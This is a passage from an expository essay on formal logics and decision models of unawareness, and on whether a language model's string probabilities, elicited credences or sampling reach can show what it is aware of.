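The earlier proof remains valid, but its conclusion is now trivial. At line 3, the event "the buyer knows that they are unaware of the lawsuit" is still empty, but its negation now contains only the six states that have vocabulary for a lawsuit, rather than all nine. The buyer knows this six-state event exactly when they are aware of the lawsuit, so the proof shows only that a buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit is unaware of it.

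The lattice also explains how the two could trade. Suppose the buyer offers $100 a share. With Schipper's figures, the buyer thinks a share is worth $100 or $120, and believes that the owner, who has not thought of the innovation, values it at exactly $100. The owner thinks a share is worth $80 or $100, and believes that the buyer values it at exactly $100. Both strictly prefer to trade, and each expects the other to be willing. Heifetz and colleagues point out that in a standard model where knowledge is always true, it could not be common knowledge that both strictly prefer to trade. The buyer would be willing only if a share were worth at least $100 in every relevant state, and the owner only if it were worth at most $100, so neither could expect a gain.

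Halpern and Rêgo note that one can treat the lattice model as an awareness structure in which awareness is generated by primitive propositions and agents know what they are aware of. The lattice has the advantage of containing each agent's own point of view. For example, the buyer's picture of the world consists of the innovation-only space and the blank state, and one could show the buyer this picture without mentioning a lawsuit.

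### How much the theorem proves

*Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) defends models with a single set of possible worlds by questioning the theorem's conditions. It also argues that how strong an objection the theorem is depends on what the model is meant to represent.

If $K$ stands for belief instead of knowledge, KU introspection is doubtful. Elliott imagines a man named Iggy who, after long talks with philosophers and psychologists, concludes that nobody is ever "aware of" a proposition, because all such talk belongs to an outdated theory of the mind. Iggy has thought a great deal about a certain proposition concerning this theory, but he believes that he is not aware of it. His belief is false, but people can have absurd beliefs about their own minds. Line 3 of the proof then fails. The example doesn't work if $K$ stands for knowledge, because nobody can know something false.

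Whether AU reflection holds depends on when two propositions count as the same. On one view, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so two descriptions of the same set express one proposition. Suppose there is an alien fruit called the skirnob, and being aware that skirnobs are poisonous is the same thing as being in a certain brain state. A neuroscientist who has never heard of skirnobs could still think "I am not in that brain state". On this view, the neuroscientist is aware of being unaware that skirnobs are poisonous, but is still unaware that they are.

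Elliott is cautious about this example. It works best if the content of a thought depends only on what is inside the thinker's head, which most people who hold this view of propositions deny. The view also makes awareness very easy to achieve. Someone who hears an alien mention skirnobs can think "the kind of fruit it just referred to is poisonous", and so may count as aware of the proposition without knowing anything else about the fruit. Elliott finds AU reflection much easier to defend if propositions instead differ whenever reasoning alone could not show that they are equivalent. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to models of knowledge than to models of belief.

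### Four senses of awareness

The conditions are also hard to judge because "aware" has several meanings. Elliott finds four in Fagin and Halpern's original work and notes that later authors have generally not clarified the term.

In one sense, being aware of a possibility means being able to entertain it. Suppose Iggy belongs to a community that has had no contact with the outside world for hundreds of years, and has no concept of a kangaroo. He cannot believe, doubt or suspend judgement about whether kangaroos live as far north as the Cape York Peninsula, because each of these requires having the thought. For Elliott, a person can entertain a thought if they have the basic representational resources to form it, whether or not they ever do. Iggy can therefore entertain "Iggy believes that Jiggy believes that Iggy believes...", even when it is too long for any human brain to hold, because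 he has the concepts of himself, his colleague Jiggy and belief.

These resources need not be words. Elliott compares two maps of Australia, neither of which shows any kangaroos. The first has a symbol for kangaroos in its key, so it represents Australia as having none. The second has no such symbol in its key, so it doesn't represent whether Australia has kangaroos.

In another sense, being aware of a possibility means consciously attending to it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of a woman who knows the colour of her phone but is not thinking about it while she reads a cookbook. She has all the concepts she needs, and a question about the phone would bring its colour to mind.

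Awareness can also mean having considered a possibility in one's reasoning. The person with the driveway may know that cities have planning rules without having considered them when choosing where to put it. This differs from attention because someone who considered the rules last week is still aware of them in this sense, even if they are thinking about something else now.

Finally, awareness can mean being able to derive something within a given time. Kubono and Tojo describe a chess player who knows all the rules but does not notice an available checkmate. If there are too many moves to search, the player might run out of time before finding it, despite having every concept needed to understand it.

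Being able to entertain a possibility is the weakest of these, because Elliott takes the other three to require it. Someone with no concept of a kangaroo cannot attend to kangaroos, reason about them or derive anything about them. The reverse does not hold, since the woman with the cookbook is able to entertain thoughts about her phone even though she is not attending to them.

The formal conditions suit some senses of awareness better than others. Symmetry is natural for entertaining a thought, because a person who can think that there are kangaroos nearby can also think that there are none. It fails for derivation, because a player who reasons correctly and can derive that a position is won cannot also derive that it isn't. If ordinary stored beliefs count as explicit, attention fits badly with the rule that explicit belief requires awareness, because the woman still believes that her phone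 is black while she thinks about dinner. Elliott also sees no strong reason to suppose that attending to two possibilities separately means attending to them in combination.

Elliott rejects generation by primitive propositions even when awareness means being able to entertain a thought. The only primitive proposition in "Jiggy is aware that it is raining" is that it is raining, but to think the whole thought, Iggy also needs the concepts of Jiggy and of awareness. An animal that can represent rain may have no concept of other minds.

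Whether plausibility holds also depends on what "unaware" means. Dekel and colleagues take it to mean failing to foresee a possibility, and they distinguish this from failing to understand a word with the example of a doctor fifty years before their paper. She was unaware of the possibility of AIDS because she had not foreseen such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she could not have answered, but she would have known that she didn't know. She would then have violated plausibility if "unaware" meant failing to understand the word.

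### Knowing that there is something one is unaware of

A person can know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things the doctor is not, and that these things could improve the treatment.

The basic logic cannot express this. If awareness is generated by primitive propositions, explicit knowledge that one is unaware of a particular $q$ requires awareness of $q$, which contradicts what one supposedly knows. Halpern and Rêgo therefore add variables that range over formulas. The doctor's knowledge becomes

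$$K_{\text{doctor}}\,\exists x\,(A_{\text{oncologist}}\,x \wedge \neg A_{\text{doctor}}\,x),$$

which means that the doctor explicitly knows there is some $x$ of which the oncologist is aware and the doctor is not. With the quantifier in front, as $\exists x\,K_{\text{doctor}}(\ldots)$, there would have to be a particular formula that the doctor knows to be missing. The difference is like that between knowing that somebody stole your wallet and knowing who did.

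*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) corrects a flaw in this logic. Under the usual assumptions, an agent could not be uncertain about whether they were aware of everything. The agent has the same awareness set in every state they consider possible, and the earlier logic also used the same language in every state, so the set covered the whole language either in all of those states or in none of them.

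The revised logic allows different states to have different languages. A doctor who is aware of three treatments can then consider two states possible, one whose language describes only those three and another whose language also describes a fourth. The doctor is aware of the same three treatments in both states, but this awareness is complete only in the first. The doctor can therefore wonder whether there is a treatment they have not thought of, without having a particular one in mind.

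### Being aware of an answer without knowing it

Kubono and Tojo object to defining explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness. Their example is about two students in a geometry exam who have to say whether a certain angle is 30 degrees.

Before its last step, the proof has shown that two sides of a triangle are equal and that the angles opposite them add up to 60 degrees. Angles opposite equal sides are equal, so each is 30 degrees. One student is aware of everything in the proof. The other is unaware of a rule about exterior angles, and so never arrives at the sum of 60 degrees. Both implicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees, because this follows from facts they implicitly know. Both are also aware of the proposition that it is 30 degrees, because the question contains it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, both therefore explicitly know the answer, although the second student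 cannot work it out.

Kubono and Tojo change the definition of explicit knowledge so that being unaware of one proposition can weaken an agent's knowledge of others. Two states look the same to an agent if they differ only in propositions that the agent is unaware of. To know a proposition explicitly, the agent must be aware of it, and the proposition must be true in every state the agent can reach by repeatedly combining two kinds of step. One kind leads to a state that looks the same as the current one, and the other leads to a state that the ordinary accessibility relation links to it.

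The example needs three states. In the real state $w$, the angles add up to 60 degrees and the answer is 30. In $v$ the answer is still 30 but the sum is not 60, and in $u$ the answer is not 30. Ordinary accessibility links $v$ and $u$ to each other but links $w$ to neither, so both students implicitly know the answer in $w$. The second student is unaware of the sum and so cannot tell $w$ from $v$. That student can therefore reach $v$ from $w$, and then $u$, where the answer is not 30, and so does not explicitly know the answer. The first student can tell $w$ from $v$, so cannot reach $u$ from $w$ and explicitly knows the answer.

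The new definition gives the same result as the old one for an agent who is aware of every proposition. For other agents, awareness of a proposition may not be enough to make implicit knowledge of it explicit. The exam question already mentions 30 degrees, so repeating it would not help the second student, who needs to become aware of the missing step.

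## Why neither a zero nor a nonzero probability settles awareness

The third premise of the original argument was that being unaware of a possibility means giving it no probability. If "probability" means string probability, a program of a few lines is a counterexample, because it can give a string some probability while being unaware of the possibility the string describes. If it means credence, the premise is closer to the truth, but only if "no probability" means having no credence at all rather than a credence of zero.

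### Positive probability without conception

A program could generate text by picking each token at random, with equal chances, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one of which ends the text. Each token would have a probability of $10^{-5}$, so every string of ten tokens, counting the end-of-sequence token, would have a probability of $10^{-50}$. A few of these strings would be sentences about helicopters, and nearly all the rest would be gibberish. The program would have no training data or hidden activations, and its probabilities would be the same in a world without helicopters. Yet it would satisfy the first premise as well as any language model does. If a positive string probability were enough for awareness, this program would be aware of helicopters and everything else its strings could describe.

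One might reply that the program is a special case because it has learned nothing. But a model that has learned from text can get its positive probabilities in much the same way. A 5-gram model counts how often each word follows each sequence of four words in its training text. Most words never follow most sequences, so the raw counts would give zeros almost everywhere. Its designer can remove the zeros by *smoothing*, for instance by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution:

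$$p(\text{word}) = 0.99 \times (\text{share of past occurrences}) + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

A word that never followed the last four words now has a probability of $10^{-7}$. If "helicopter" were in the vocabulary but not in the training text, it would have that probability after every sequence the model had seen, because of a decision by the designer.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) includes text generated by a 5-gram model smoothed in this way. One sample starts as a medical description and then breaks down into unrelated words, including "uncle", "cowork" and "Volvo". Once the model draws a word that never followed the previous four in training, the new sequence is also absent from the training data, so the model has no counts to use and can only draw from the uniform part.

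### A sentence and its negation

Credences and string probabilities also follow different rules. A coherent agent's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to one, so they cannot both be tiny. As strings, "The surgeon arrived by helicopter" and "The surgeon did not arrive by helicopter" could easily both have a probability below $10^{-10}$, because there are so many other things to write. A sentence and its negation can also both be likely to appear. If a prompt describes someone pulling the petals off a daisy, the continuation will probably contain both "he loves me" and "he loves me not".

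*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show that a probability over words can stand for different things. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Three models could give "heads" different probabilities and all be working perfectly. A model that continues text the way people write it should match how often people write "heads" in such texts, which may be more often than coins land that way. A model that has to predict the next toss should give "heads" a probability of one, because always answering "heads" is right more often than any other policy. Only a model that reports the chance itself should give 0.6.

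The first of these gaps, between what people write and what happens, is called reporting bias. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, a string may have a low probability only because the possibility it describes is too obvious or too dull to write about.

### Where a network's small probabilities come from

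A neural language model has no explicit uniform component, but Hewitt and colleagues suggest thinking of it as if it had one. They write its distribution over the next word as

$$P_\theta = \lambda P^* + (1-\lambda)\,Q,$$

where $P^*$ is the true distribution of next words in that context, $Q$ is close to uniform, and $\lambda$ is close to one. Their explanation is the heavy training penalty for giving almost no probability to a word that then occurs. Developers often train on each text only once, so the network keeps meeting new text. Unless it can work out exactly which words are impossible in a context, it will have a lower loss if it leaves a little probability on all of them.

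With this hedge, a word that never occurs in the context gets a probability of at most 0.2/50,000, or four in a million, if $\lambda$ is at least 0.8, $Q$ is exactly uniform and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. On this account, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing and recover the words that $P^*$ allows.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the account is an idealisation. Not every small probability is a hedge, because networks also generalise. A model may give probability to "home" in a context where it has only seen "house". Some of the probability the pre-1931 model gives to "helicopter" could also come from generalisation, but that generalisation might be about spelling. The model may have learned from "helicoid" and "pterodactyl" how English builds words out of Greek parts, without having any idea of a machine that hovers.

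*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) shows when the probability a model gives a token proves that the token's true probability is nonzero. Suppose the model's log-probability is never more than $\delta$ below the true one, so that every token gets at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. If token $i$ has a true probability of zero, the other tokens' true probabilities sum to one, so the model must give those tokens a total of at least $e^{-\delta}$. That leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for token $i$. Any token to which the model gives a higher probability than that must therefore have a nonzero true probability.

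If the model might give some token only half its true probability, $e^{-\delta}$ is 0.5, and the proof covers only tokens with a probability above 0.5, which excludes every token in the tail.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore developed another test based on the softmax bottleneck, which would make a perfectly trained network produce the same output for many different true distributions. The test accepts a token if all of those distributions give it a positive probability, because the true distribution must then do so too, however low the token's probability in the output. After only the word "Taylor", a version of this test for GPT-2 XL accepts many plausible tokens with low probabilities and rejects some implausible ones with higher probabilities.

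Even a perfect test of this kind would show which tokens somebody might write in a given place, not what the model is aware of. Finlayson and colleagues note that it is unclear what the "true" distribution of a language is, and use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

### What string probability can reveal

String probability is still useful evidence if researchers compare the right strings. Linguists have debated a similar problem with grammar. Some theories say an ideal grammar would give every ungrammatical sentence a probability of zero, but language models never do this. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) propose that a string's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and whether they express it grammatically.

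A string's message can easily affect its probability more than its grammaticality does. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. No single probability cut-off can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings across all lengths. Grammatical sentences can be any length, so for any ungrammatical string with a positive probability, infinitely many grammatical ones have a lower probability.

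Hu and colleagues tested several measures based on string probability, including ones that correct for length and word frequency, on mixed collections of English sentences. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no measure scored above 0.75. But in pairs of sentences that differed in a single respect and had nearly the same message, the grammatical sentence was more probable about 80% of the time. Researchers who look for grammatical knowledge in a model's activations also have to separate it from string probability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) does this by fitting probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability alone should then fail on new sentences.

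A sentence's probability is unlikely to settle whether a language model is aware of what the sentence describes. The probability of one sentence about a helicopter depends on how often people mention helicopters, how they word such sentences and how the network spreads probability across possible strings. A controlled comparison could separate some of these factors, but no threshold on the raw probability could.

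### Three contracts

If a model or a person does have credences, being unaware of an event is still different from giving it a credence of zero. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* shows that the two lead to different choices. In that paper, Schipper recalls a referee who said it was folk wisdom among readers of the literature on unawareness that the two are the same, but who did not know whether this was true.

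The example is about buying a firm that may face a lawsuit. There are three contracts, which are otherwise the same:

1. The buyer is responsible for the lawsuit.
2. The seller is responsible for it.
3. The seller is responsible for it, but the buyer pays the seller extra compensation if there is no lawsuit.

Suppose a share is worth $100, the lawsuit would cost $20 a share, as before, and the compensation in the third contract is $5 a share. The table shows what a share is worth to four buyers under each contract.

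| Buyer | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the lawsuit a one in ten chance | $98 | $100 | $95.50 |
| Is certain there will be no lawsuit | $100 | $100 | $95 |
| Is certain there will be a lawsuit | $80 | $100 | $100 |
| Has never thought of a lawsuit | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A buyer who is certain that nobody will sue and one who has never thought of a lawsuit behave identically when offered only the first two contracts. They behave differently when offered the third, because the certain buyer expects to pay the compensation and dislikes the contract, while the unaware buyer misses the clause and sees no difference. A buyer with credences could be indifferent between all three only by giving zero probability to both the lawsuit and its absence, which no probability distribution allows.

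Schipper proves a general version of this. Let $f_E g$ be an option that pays out like $f$ if the event $E$ occurs and like $g$ otherwise. $E$ is null for an agent if the agent is indifferent between $f_E g$ and $h_E g$ for all $f$, $g$ and $h$. The agent is unaware of $E$ if and only if both $E$ and $\neg E$ are null for it. If the agent gives $E$ a credence of zero, $E is null but $\neg E$ is not, because the agent is certain of $\neg E$ and therefore cares what it gets in that case.

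The result depends on an assumption about how the agent understands its options. In Schipper's model, an option is a label, such as "invest in firm X", and the agent interprets it with the awareness it already has. Schipper also considers agents who read all the fine print, so that looking at a contract can make them aware of what it covers. In that case, choices reveal very little about unawareness, because reading the third contract would make the agent aware of the lawsuit.

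### No number at all

In Schipper's model, the unaware buyer has no credence in a lawsuit. The model uses the lattice of state spaces from the previous section, and each agent assigns probabilities only to the states in one space. A buyer who has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit might assign probability one half to each of the states $n$ and $\neg n$. Neither state specifies whether there is a lawsuit, so the buyer's probability of a lawsuit is undefined.

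Schipper still forces a zero into the model by putting the states of all the spaces into one set and giving probability zero to every state outside the agent's own space. For the firm, this set has nine states. The buyer's $n$ and $\neg n$ each keep probability one half, and the other seven states get zero. The lawsuit and its negation are made up entirely of states among those seven, so both events have probability zero. Their probabilities do not have to add up to one, because three of the nine states belong to neither event.

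These probabilities predict the same choices as the original ones. Someone who cares only about predicting behaviour might conclude that unawareness is a kind of zero probability. Schipper calls the resulting theory "impersonal" expected utility and gives three reasons for preferring the original theory.

Zero now has two meanings, since the buyer gives probability zero both to events they have ruled out and to events they have never thought of, even though the two lead to different choices. A modeller also has to know the lattice to use the big set, because the set alone doesn't show that one group of three states is the negation of the other.

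The most important reason is that the probabilities are not the buyer's own. Nobody can sensibly say "I give the lawsuit probability zero because I am unaware of it", since saying so requires thinking of the lawsuit. Decision theorists often describe people as if they calculated with probabilities, without claiming that they do, but a person could at least adopt those probabilities and reason with them. The unaware buyer could not reason with these impersonal probabilities without becoming aware of the lawsuit. Schipper points out that the big set is an ordinary state space, so the theorem of Dekel and colleagues applies to it.

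The softmax's probability for "helicopter" partly resembles these impersonal probabilities. An outside observer can use it to predict what the pre-1931 model will write, and it is correct for that purpose, but this does not mean that the model has an opinion about helicopters.

### Belief to degree zero

*Probabilistic Unawareness* (2016) formalizes the difference between a probability of zero and an undefined probability. Its logic has a formula $L_a\varphi$ for every rational number $a$ from zero to one, which means that the agent believes $\varphi$ to at least degree $a$. In the standard version of the logic, $L_0\varphi$ is an axiom, since every probability is at least zero. This axiom implies that every agent has some degree of belief, possibly zero, in every proposition, so the standard logic assumes full awareness.

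The revised logic replaces the axiom with an equivalence:

$$L_0\varphi \leftrightarrow A\varphi.$$

An agent believes a proposition to at least degree zero if and only if the agent is aware of that proposition. Believing it to exactly degree zero therefore requires awareness. An unaware agent has no degree of belief in the proposition, not even zero, and has no degree of belief that it lacks one. Schipper reports the same equivalence for the lattice model with probabilities.

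The paper's example is Pierre, who wants to rent a house for his holiday. His choice depends on whether the house is within a kilometre of the sea, of a bar, and of an airport. If Pierre has thought of all three, he distinguishes eight possible situations. If he has never thought of airports, he distinguishes only four, each of which covers both the case with an airport nearby and the case without. Suppose he has not thought of airports and believes there is at least a one in two chance that the house is near the sea. The statement "it is near the sea and an airport, or near the sea and not an airport" is logically equivalent to "it is near the sea", but Pierre does not believe it to any degree, because he has not thought of airports.

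Stated more exactly, the third premise is that anyone who has a credence in a possibility, even a credence of zero, is aware of it. This is true on both accounts, but the argument about language models still fails because giving a string a positive probability does not amount to having a credence in the possibility.

### Asking the model for its credence

There is an obvious way to look for the missing credence, which is to ask. Wagner and Abend recommend having a model state its probabilities in words or numbers, because its answer is then about events and not about how people describe them. The other method is to ask a yes-or-no question and use the probabilities of the answers. *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes asking "Is it the case that $p$?", adding up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, $as(p)$, and all the ways to disagree, $ds(p)$, and defining the model's credence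 as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) rejects this kind of definition after trying simpler ones. Using the probability of "Yes" alone would ignore "sure" and "absolutely". Adding those words still leaves some probability on words that don't answer the question, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke". Dividing by the total for yes and no answers excludes those words, but it also excludes "perhaps" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the question. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". The result can also change with the question's wording, for example between "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

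The decoder's settings also affect the number. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, halving the temperature squares their ratio, from 4 to 16, and raises the supposed credence in "yes" from 0.8 to 0.94. The paper suggests that one could avoid this by always using the training temperature, which is usually one.

The definition has a worse problem as a way to detect unawareness, because it produces a number whatever is going on inside the model. The formula is undefined only if $as(p)$ and $ds(p)$ are both zero, which the softmax rules out. Even the program that picks tokens at random gets a credence of one half in every proposition if "yes" and "no" are the only answers that count, because it gives each a probability of $10^{-5}$.

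The definition also makes the shares for "yes" and "no" add up to one, so they cannot both be zero, whereas both are zero for the unaware buyer in the impersonal theory. Asking about $p$ and $\neg p$ in separate questions removes this constraint. *Are language models rational?* allows that a model trained only to imitate text might then give both a credence above one half. Those credences would be incoherent, but they would not amount to unawareness, because an unaware agent has no credence in either.

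*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) separately records the probability that the division removes. It calls this "unexpressed mass", the probability of everything outside a declared list of answers. A large unexpressed mass doesn't establish unawareness, because it can have other causes. A model that had no idea what a helicopter was might put most of its probability outside the list, on replies such as "What do you mean?", but a model that declined to give opinions would also have a large unexpressed mass, and so would the random program.

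Another difficulty is that asking about a possibility can make someone aware of it. If someone asks Pierre how likely it is that the house is near an airport, he becomes aware of airports and has to divide each of his four situations in two. *Probabilistic Unawareness* leaves open how he should divide their probabilities, but rejects simply splitting them equally. Pierre forms his credence because of the question, so his answer is not evidence that he had one before.

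The question may also change his other beliefs. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes an agent who thinks he is aware of everything relevant, sees someone else act strangely, and concludes that the other person is irrational. When he later becomes aware of a fact he had never considered, he realises that he did not fully understand the situation. He now thinks it more likely that the other person had good reasons, although he has learned nothing else about that person.

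Asking a language model about a possibility likewise puts that possibility into the text the model is working from. Schipper's contracts would do the same, because a prompt containing all three would mention the lawsuit. To find out whether an idea would have come up unprompted, a researcher has to compare what the model does with and without the mention.

A model may also remain unaware of a possibility after someone names it, and the formula will still produce a number. Suppose someone asks the pre-1931 model whether a helicopter could lift a sailor off a wreck, and the formula gives a credence of 0.3. That number could come from a model that understood the machine but doubted its engine, or from one that took "helicopter" for the name of a ship.

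## Unawareness as being out of reach of sampling

Unawareness might require only a very small probability rather than zero. On this proposal, a model is unaware of a possibility when it would practically never produce an answer that mentions it. The pre-1931 model gives "helicopter" a positive probability in its answer about the sailors on a wreck, but that probability may be so small that a user could ask every day for a lifetime and never see the word.

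An answer should count as mentioning the idea even if it rejects it. Otherwise the proposal would confuse unawareness with disbelief, since a model convinced that no engine is light enough would also rarely recommend a hovering machine. Schipper's test for unawareness likewise covers both an event and its negation. Here, that means neither "a hovering machine could reach them" nor "a hovering machine could not reach them" appears in the sampled answers.

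### A threshold in place of zero

"Practically never" depends on how often someone samples. Let $s$ be the probability that a single answer mentions the idea, for a particular prompt and decoding method. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ answers mentions it is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

The idea is *reachable* with $n$ samples if this chance exceeds a stated threshold, such as 95%.

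Suppose $s$ is one in a million. With 1,000 samples, the chance of seeing the idea at least once is about 0.1%, so it is out of reach. With ten million samples, the chance is 99.995%. On this proposal, then, the same model could be unaware of something relative to the number of samples one user draws and aware of it relative to a whole company's traffic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about safety, that at 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily.

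In practice nobody knows $s$, and researchers have to estimate it from samples. If none of $n$ answers mentions the idea, $s$ may still be positive, but it is probably not large. To get an upper bound, we look for the value $u$ at which $n$ misses in a row would have a probability of only 5%. This means solving $(1-u)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 answers without a mention, the 95% upper bound on $s$ is about 0.3%, and after 8,192 it is about 0.037%. A thousand misses are therefore weak evidence about rates below one in a thousand, and they can't distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

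### Adding up the ways to say something

The probability $s$ must be that of the idea, not of one sentence that expresses it. Suppose a model writes a 200-token paragraph that is fairly predictable for it, with an average surprise of one nat per token, which corresponds to a probability of $1/e$, or about 0.37. The probability of the whole paragraph is still only $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, so in practice nobody will get that exact paragraph again by sampling. If a model were unaware of every string that is this unlikely to be sampled, it would be unaware of nearly everything it writes.

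We therefore have to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express the idea. If $C$ is the set of those strings, then

$$s = \sum_{\sigma \in C} p(\sigma).$$

For the helicopter, $C$ includes every answer that uses the word "helicopter" and every answer that describes such a machine without using the word. No one could list them all, so researchers sample answers and have a person, a program or another model judge each one.

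The estimate then depends on how answers are judged. Wu and colleagues found that one model often gave answers in formats that the checking program did not accept, such as palindromes with spaces between the letters and fractions in typesetting code. They changed the program to accept these, because otherwise the model would have seemed unable to reach answers it was already giving.

A judge can also be too generous. A program that picks random whole numbers from 1 to 100 has a 95% chance of correctly answering any question whose answer is a whole number in that range within 300 attempts. Luck can bring short answers within reach, but it almost never produces a paragraph that explains how a machine could hover. Reach is therefore better evidence of a model's ideas when the judge looks at the explanation as well as the final answer.

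### What training brings within reach

Whether a model can reach an answer by sampling has become a practical issue in research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether the method gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

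A softmax gives every string positive probability both before and after training, so the set of strings with positive probability cannot settle whether a model is unaware of something. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues instead use *empirical support*, the set of questions for which a model gives at least one verified answer in a fixed number of samples. They sample at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, so some strings have a probability of exactly zero under their settings.

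In one comparison, they tested ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model given a long course of this training, against the model it started from. Both answered the same 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, coding, logic and general knowledge, with 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and 2,048 in the other subjects. Both models solved 2,388 questions at least once, and neither solved 793. Only the trained model solved another 48, while only the original solved the remaining 175.

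The next table shows the percentage of questions solved on two of the tasks. One is a hard version of graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that connected points have different colours. The other is counting the legs of a group of animals.

| Attempts per question | Colouring, original | Colouring, ProRL | Legs, original | Legs, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 96% | 4% | 28% |
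| 16 | 58% | 100% | 16% | 30% |
| 128 | 88% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 98% | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | – | – |

On the colouring task, someone who tried each question once might conclude that the original model could not solve most of them. With 2,048 attempts, it solves them all. Training made it easier to get solutions that the original model could already produce. On the leg-counting task, the trained model does better than the original with few attempts but worse with many. Some of the original model's successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses, since the answer is a single number and, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, checking a final answer can miss faulty reasoning.

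The 48 gained questions do not show that the original model lacked the ideas it needed. For a question it missed in all 2,048 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success is still about 0.15% per attempt. Likewise, the trained model might solve some of the 175 lost questions with more samples.

A simple calculation shows how training can greatly extend reach without adding anything new. Let $c$ be the original probability of a correct answer to one question. In an idealised version of the training, the probability becomes

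$$c' = \frac{e^{\beta}c}{1-c+e^{\beta}c},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more weight on the reward. If $c$ is one in a thousand and $e^{\beta}$ is 999, $c'$ is exactly one half. Every correct answer becomes more likely by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same, and an answer with zero probability keeps it.

This idealised training could never lose a question, so it cannot explain the 175 losses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training on some problems changes a model's general preferences among strategies, which can make the model much less likely to use a strategy that other problems need. In the paper's experiments, training most often improves results on one attempt and worsens them on 1,024, especially in mathematics. In one exception, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics improved on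 a puzzle called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for new strategies. They took 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions, and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But an approach's absence from 16 answers is compatible with the original model having a probability as high as 17% of using it, so a little more sampling may have produced many of these approaches from the original model.

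### Probabilities too small to sample

Measuring how far out of reach an idea is requires estimating $s$ even when ordinary sampling finds nothing. Wu and Hilton (2024) pose this problem for small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They point out that if a probability is far below $1/n$, plain sampling with $n$ samples almost always estimates it as zero, whether the true value is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

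One of their solutions is importance sampling. A researcher samples from a second distribution that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. If the second distribution makes an outcome a thousand times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The average is then correct for the original distribution, as long as the second distribution can produce every relevant outcome.

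Wu and Hilton study models that always pick the top-ranked token, and ask how often a random input makes the model pick a given token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, separate this from the question of how often a random answer to a fixed prompt has some property. The sailors' question is of the second kind, because the prompt stays the same and only the answers vary.

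For a fixed prompt, Liu and colleagues offer a method that samples only from the original model. It starts many answers in parallel and gives each an equal weight. At regular intervals it groups the unfinished answers by how promising they look, makes extra copies in groups with few members, and drops some answers from crowded ones. This copying and dropping leaves each group's total weight unchanged. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 unfinished stories look promising, with a combined weight of 0.01. If the method expands this group to 500 copies, each has a weight of 0.00002. If five of the copies end with the rare event and no other story does, the event's estimated probability is 0.0001.

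Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, but a poor grouping makes individual runs very unreliable. They tested the method on a small story-writing model, using a prompt about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet and treating a toxic continuation as the rare event. Ordinary sampling produced 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 samples, a frequency of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. The new method used 14,336 samples per run. With that many samples, ordinary sampling would have a 16% chance of finding at least one toxic story.

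The two most accurate versions gave average estimates of $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ over 40 runs. Both grouped the stories by the model's hidden activations early on and by a toxicity score later. However, their estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself, and Liu and colleagues estimated only about a twofold gain over ordinary sampling. When they grouped the stories at random, 91% of runs returned zero.

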